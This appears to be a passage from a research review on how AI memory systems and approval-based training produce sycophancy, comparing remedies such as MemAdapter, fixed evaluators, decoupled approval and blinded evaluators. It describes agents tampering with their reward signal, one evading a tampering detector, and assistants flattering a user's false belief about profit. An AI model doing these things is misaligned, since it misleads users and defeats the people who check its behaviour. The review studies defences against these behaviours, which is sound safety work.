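Keeping every lesson was worse than having no memory, even though all the lessons came from real outcomes. The full system differs from the others in several ways, so the test can't show how much the logs contributed. The test also covers only one kind of prediction in a mostly rising market. Share prices don't depend on whether anyone liked the forecast, and Cui and colleagues did not test a log that mixed results with user reactions. Such a log would need a separate column for approval, because otherwise a rule that Ana loved would be recorded as successful even if it never made money.

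The system removes retired rules from the prompt. Yang and colleagues' system can instead show the model an old entry marked as no longer true. That gives the model more context, but old notes can still influence it somewhat. In one of Xiang and colleagues' cases, a user asked for resources on Indian classical music. The agent recommended suitable ones but still connected them to the user's earlier interest in Pacific Island texts and rhythms.

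### Limiting what a note can support

Notes that are true and well labelled can still lead a model to wrong answers. *MemAdapter* tested this with 75 questions, 25 from each of three benchmarks. The researchers checked by hand that every memory was accurate and relevant but could not settle the question. A model answered 72 questions correctly (96.0%) without the memories and 58 (77.3%) with them. In all 14 reversals, the new answer followed the memory. This shows that deleting false notes wouldn't be enough to prevent such errors. It doesn't show what accurate memories do in ordinary use, because the researchers chose or rebuilt the questions so that the memories had nothing to contribute to the answer.

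*MemAdapter* leaves the stored notes unchanged and limits their use in three steps. Suppose Ana asks in February how to raise profit, and the assistant retrieves the note "Ana believes the October discount worked."

1. **Counterfactual induction.** The model imagines different tasks in which the note might come up and writes down what it could support in each. Here, the note could help the assistant decide what to explain about margins, but it couldn't support a claim about profit.
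2. **Context-aware reflection.** The model compares these limits with the actual request and the evidence in the prompt, then writes an instruction for using the note. The instruction might be to discuss a discount because Ana is interested in one, without counting October as a success.
3. **Evidence-based reasoning.** The model writes the answer together with a private list of the source for each main part. It checks that the sources support those parts and that no note has gone beyond its instruction.

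In one published case, a user who likes a backup service called Northstar wants to store large video files they will rarely open. Pine Archive is cheaper for this and has passed two full restore tests. A model with the plain memories recommends Northstar, but with the three steps it recommends Pine Archive and mentions Northstar's convenience as a reason the user might still prefer it.

The table shows average accuracy on Xiang and colleagues' five tasks, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model. The warning comes from Bensal and colleagues' study.

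| Memory system | Plain memories | Warning in the prompt | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 49.4% | 65.6% | 85.5% |
| A-Mem | 71.9% | 88.3% | 90.5% |
| LightMem | 37.0% | 52.8% | 86.9% |

With A-Mem, the warning worked nearly as well as the three steps. With LightMem, the rise from 4.3% to 97.0% on conflicts between a preference and evidence is surprising, because Xiang and colleagues had found that LightMem seldom retrieved the evidence. Perhaps it retrieved the evidence more often in these runs, or perhaps the model learned to reject whatever the user preferred, which is always right in that task.

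On PersistBench, a benchmark that counts a failure if any of three answers is sycophantic, the method lowered Mem0's failure rate from 76.5% to 52.0%. The rate stayed above 50% with all five memory systems in the study. The method also removed some useful personalisation. When GPT-5.6 Sol used A-Mem, its accuracy on tasks that call for a personal preference fell from 79.7% to 70.7%. Answers took 6.6 to 7.0 seconds on average, about as long as with the other remedies, but the study gives no times for plain answers.

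The method uses only evidence already in the prompt. If the prompt includes Ana's accounts, the method can stop her belief from overriding them. If the prompt contains only "the October discount worked", with no figures and no indication of whose claim it is, the model may well base its answer on that false note.

### Judging revisions by a fixed test

Yang and colleagues also have an AI coding agent improve the harness, their name for the code that selects memories and presents them to the model. The agent reads records of failures and writes a change to the code. A model from a different family rejects changes that merely exploit quirks of the benchmark. A fixed evaluator then scores the new version on a set of questions, and later changes are also tested on users whose data the agent has not seen.

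In one failure, the system stored messages such as "please forget that I take sertraline" as especially worth remembering. After a repair, it handled eight of nine such cases correctly, up from none. Four further changes raised accuracy from 54.2% to 60.7% on 1,317 questions used during development. A later change raised accuracy from 63.4% to 67.7% on 5,000 questions about unseen users, though accuracy on questions involving private data fell from 91.8% to 88.1%.

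The coding agent can't raise its score by pleasing anyone, because neither it nor the users control the evaluator. But the evaluator measures whether answers suit the user and respect requests to forget, so a version that kept repeating Ana's claim about the discount might not lose points. To protect her, the fixed test would have to include shops whose owners are wrong about their profits, with financial records that show the error.

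Yang and colleagues next plan to learn from users by treating each memory that a user corrects or deletes as a failure to fix. This makes sense if Ana corrects a note about how long she likes replies to be. But if she deletes "the October discount cut profit" because she doesn't believe it, the coding agent might conclude that the system should stop storing such facts. The same evaluator would still have to approve the change, but that helps only if the evaluator's questions cover this kind of mistake.

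### Questions with known answers

Before using Ana's approval, a developer could measure how often she approves of wrong answers. This requires questions whose answers the developer can establish without her, such as which product sold best last month. The developer can check a random sample of the assistant's past answers against her accounts and see how she reacted to the right and wrong ones, without giving her false answers on purpose.

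Let a be the share of right answers she approves of and b the share of wrong ones. If p is the share of all answers that are right, her overall approval rate is

approval rate = ap + b(1 − p)

Rearranging gives an estimate of accuracy from approval:

p = (approval rate − b) / (a − b)

If Ana approves 80% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, as in the earlier figures, an approval rate of 78% implies that 60% of the answers are right, and a rate of 77% implies 40%. A one-point change in approval moves the estimate by 20 points because she approves right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. The main benefit of measuring a and b would be to learn that her approval is nearly useless for estimating how many answers are right.

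Even to show that 80% and 75% differ by two standard errors, a common threshold, the developer would need about 550 right answers and 550 wrong ones. One user won't supply that many in a reasonable time. Pooling data from many users would, but the average could hide a small group who reward harmful advice, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

The questions must also cover the user's mistaken beliefs. Ana may reject wrong answers about which product sold best and still approve any answer that praises her discount. Wen and colleagues used known answers to measure how often paid evaluators approved errors, so the measurement is practical. Using it to decide how much a memory system should trust a particular user is still a proposal.

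### Rating an action that the system did not take

Another problem with training on approval is that a system's actions can affect the ratings it receives. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, give the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks how satisfied its user is. It could learn to make the user easier to satisfy, or just more inclined to give high ratings.

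Their remedy separates the action that the system takes from the action that a person rates. In each situation s, the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws an action a from the system's current policy, π, which gives each possible action a probability.
2. It draws another action k from the same policy, independently of a.
3. The system carries out a, and the person rates k.
4. Training makes k more likely if the rating is high and less likely if it is low.

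The update to the system's adjustable numbers, θ, is

θ_new = θ + α d ∇ log π(k | s)

Here d is the rating the system receives, and α sets the step size. The term ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in which θ must move to make k more likely.

Suppose that taking a adds some amount c to the next rating, whatever that rating is about. The system then receives d = δ(k) + c, where δ(k) is the person's real approval of k. Since a and k are independent, so are c and k, and the average effect of c on the update is

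E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)] = E[c] × 0 = 0

The second average is zero because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so pushing every action up by the same amount leaves those probabilities unchanged. The distortion makes individual updates noisier but doesn't favour any action.

Suppose an agent can either do its task, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper with the rating device, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. It currently chooses each option half the time.

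| Action | Deserved rating | Recorded rating if people rate the action taken | Average recorded rating if people rate a separate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Tamper | 0 | 10 | 5 |

If people rate the action just taken, tampering scores 9 points higher than doing the task. If they rate a separately drawn action, half of the ratings arrive just after tampering, so both averages rise by 5 points and doing the task still scores 1 point higher.

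Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the agent's feedback, so the agent could change the feedback by pushing a block. The table shows the results for a task where the agent could also unlock a door to reach a more valuable apple.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
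| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Switching from rewards to approval accounts for most of the improvement. Approval already reflects an action's long-term effects, so the agent learns only from the rating of each step and has no reason to set up chances to tamper later. Drawing the rated action separately then removed two thirds of the remaining tampering, or about half with another learning algorithm. The detector failed because the agent found a way of moving the blocks that didn't trigger it. In these experiments, the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards rather than from people, so it was accurate from the start.

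### A good mood and a bias towards agreement

An assistant could use the same method by sending Ana one reply and asking her to rate another that it drafted separately. Suppose the reply she receives puts her in such a good mood that she adds one point to whatever she rates next. An accurate draft that deserves 3 gets 4, and a flattering one that deserves 2 gets 3. The accurate draft still scores higher, so a mood that raises every rating equally fits the assumption in the proof.

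Now suppose Ana adds two points only to drafts that agree with her. The accurate draft stays at 3 and the flattering one rises to 4. The distortion depends on the draft she is rating, regardless of which reply the assistant sent. In the formula, c becomes c(k), and the average of c(k) ∇ log π(k | s) is generally not zero. This term pushes the model towards agreement, just as ordinary training on her ratings would.

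Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that a constant distortion is too strong an assumption for many real settings. They call the exceptions "self-aggrandizing actions", meaning actions that raise their own ratings. They suspect that the method might still work if such actions are rare enough, but agreeing with users isn't rare in an ordinary assistant.

A more basic difficulty is that even if the method worked perfectly, it would train the assistant to give answers Ana approves of, including the false one about her profit. The proof shows that the method recovers the person's real approval. Nobody has tampered with Ana's rating, and she really does approve of the flattering draft.

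Persuasion falls between mood and belief. If the reply Ana receives convinces her that discounts work, she will probably rate drafts higher when they recommend discounts and lower when they question them. The separate draw prevents the persuasive reply from being rewarded for its own effect on her. But if the assistant often sends such replies, her ratings will increasingly favour drafts that say the same. Everitt and colleagues' theorem shows that any guarantee needs an assumption about how ratings go wrong, and the assumption made here doesn't cover sycophancy.

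### Evaluators who can't see the opinion

A developer can remove bias towards Ana's opinion by using evaluators who don't know her opinion and so can't adjust their verdicts to match it. They would receive October's accounts, the question of whether the discount raised profit, and the assistant's answer, but not Ana's message, her rating or the stored notes. Liang and colleagues took a similar precaution when they hid the conversation from the model that simulated the result of a purchase.

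Of the designs that Uesato and colleagues describe, the closest to blinded evaluation is the counterfactual oracle, an earlier proposal for systems that answer questions. Developers would train such a system only on feedback about answers that its human supervisor had not read, so an answer couldn't earn a reward by influencing the supervisor. A blinded evaluator, by contrast, sees the answer but not the user's opinion.

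An evaluator can infer Ana's opinion from the answer itself if it includes a line like "You were right to trust your instincts". A program could reduce the answer to its factual claim, such as "the October discount raised profit", and pass only that to the evaluator. To test the blinding, the developer could ask evaluators to guess what the user believes. Users are often right, so an evaluator who knows the correct answer will guess better than chance. If the blinding works, the evaluators should do no better than someone who knows only the correct answer.

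Blinded evaluators can still make Ana's mistake if they share her belief that discounts are profitable. Ana may also not want strangers to read her accounts. A model could read them instead, but it might make some of the same errors as the assistant.

Ana's rating still matters for tone and length, but adding it to the evaluator's blinded verdict is risky because a high rating can outweigh a factual error. Suppose she gives a flattering false reply 5 points and an accurate one 3, while the evaluator gives them 0 and 1. The false reply wins by 5 to 4. It would be safer to discard replies that fail the factual check and use her ratings to choose among the rest. Her ratings would then affect only how the assistant tells her about October's loss.

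### The designs compared

The table sets out what each design would do with Ana's belief that the discount worked.

| Design | Source of truth | What it would catch | What it would miss | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stores and provenance labels | None of their own; they record where a claim came from | Her opinion presented as a fact about the shop | A wrong label, or a false claim with no outside figures beside it | Tests of recall and personalisation |
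| Write gate with outside support | Accounts, documents and independent sources | Several notes that all come from her one message | Errors that the sources share, and figures that nobody supplies | Tests on agents' work records, with poor results on outside data |
| Append-only evidence log | Later outcomes | A rule about discounts that keeps losing money | What she would have earned without the discount | One test, on share prices |
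| *MemAdapter* | Evidence already in the prompt | Advice to discount that rests only on her belief | Accounts missing from the prompt | Tests on three benchmarks |
| Fixed evaluator, as in Yang and colleagues | Test answers that users can't change | Software changes that make the assistant repeat false beliefs, if the test includes such cases | Anything the test leaves out | Tests of personalisation, not of whether users' claims are true |
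| Known-answer questions | Answers that the developer has checked | Her habit of approving wrong answers almost as often as right ones | False beliefs that the questions don't touch | Research on paid evaluators; only a proposal for memory systems |
| Decoupled approval | Her own approval | Replies that earn high ratings by cheering her up | Her preference for answers that agree with her | Tests in simulated worlds, without human raters |
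| Blinded evaluators | Other people's or models' reading of the accounts | Congratulations that contradict the figures | Mistakes that the evaluators share with her | Only a proposal for this use |
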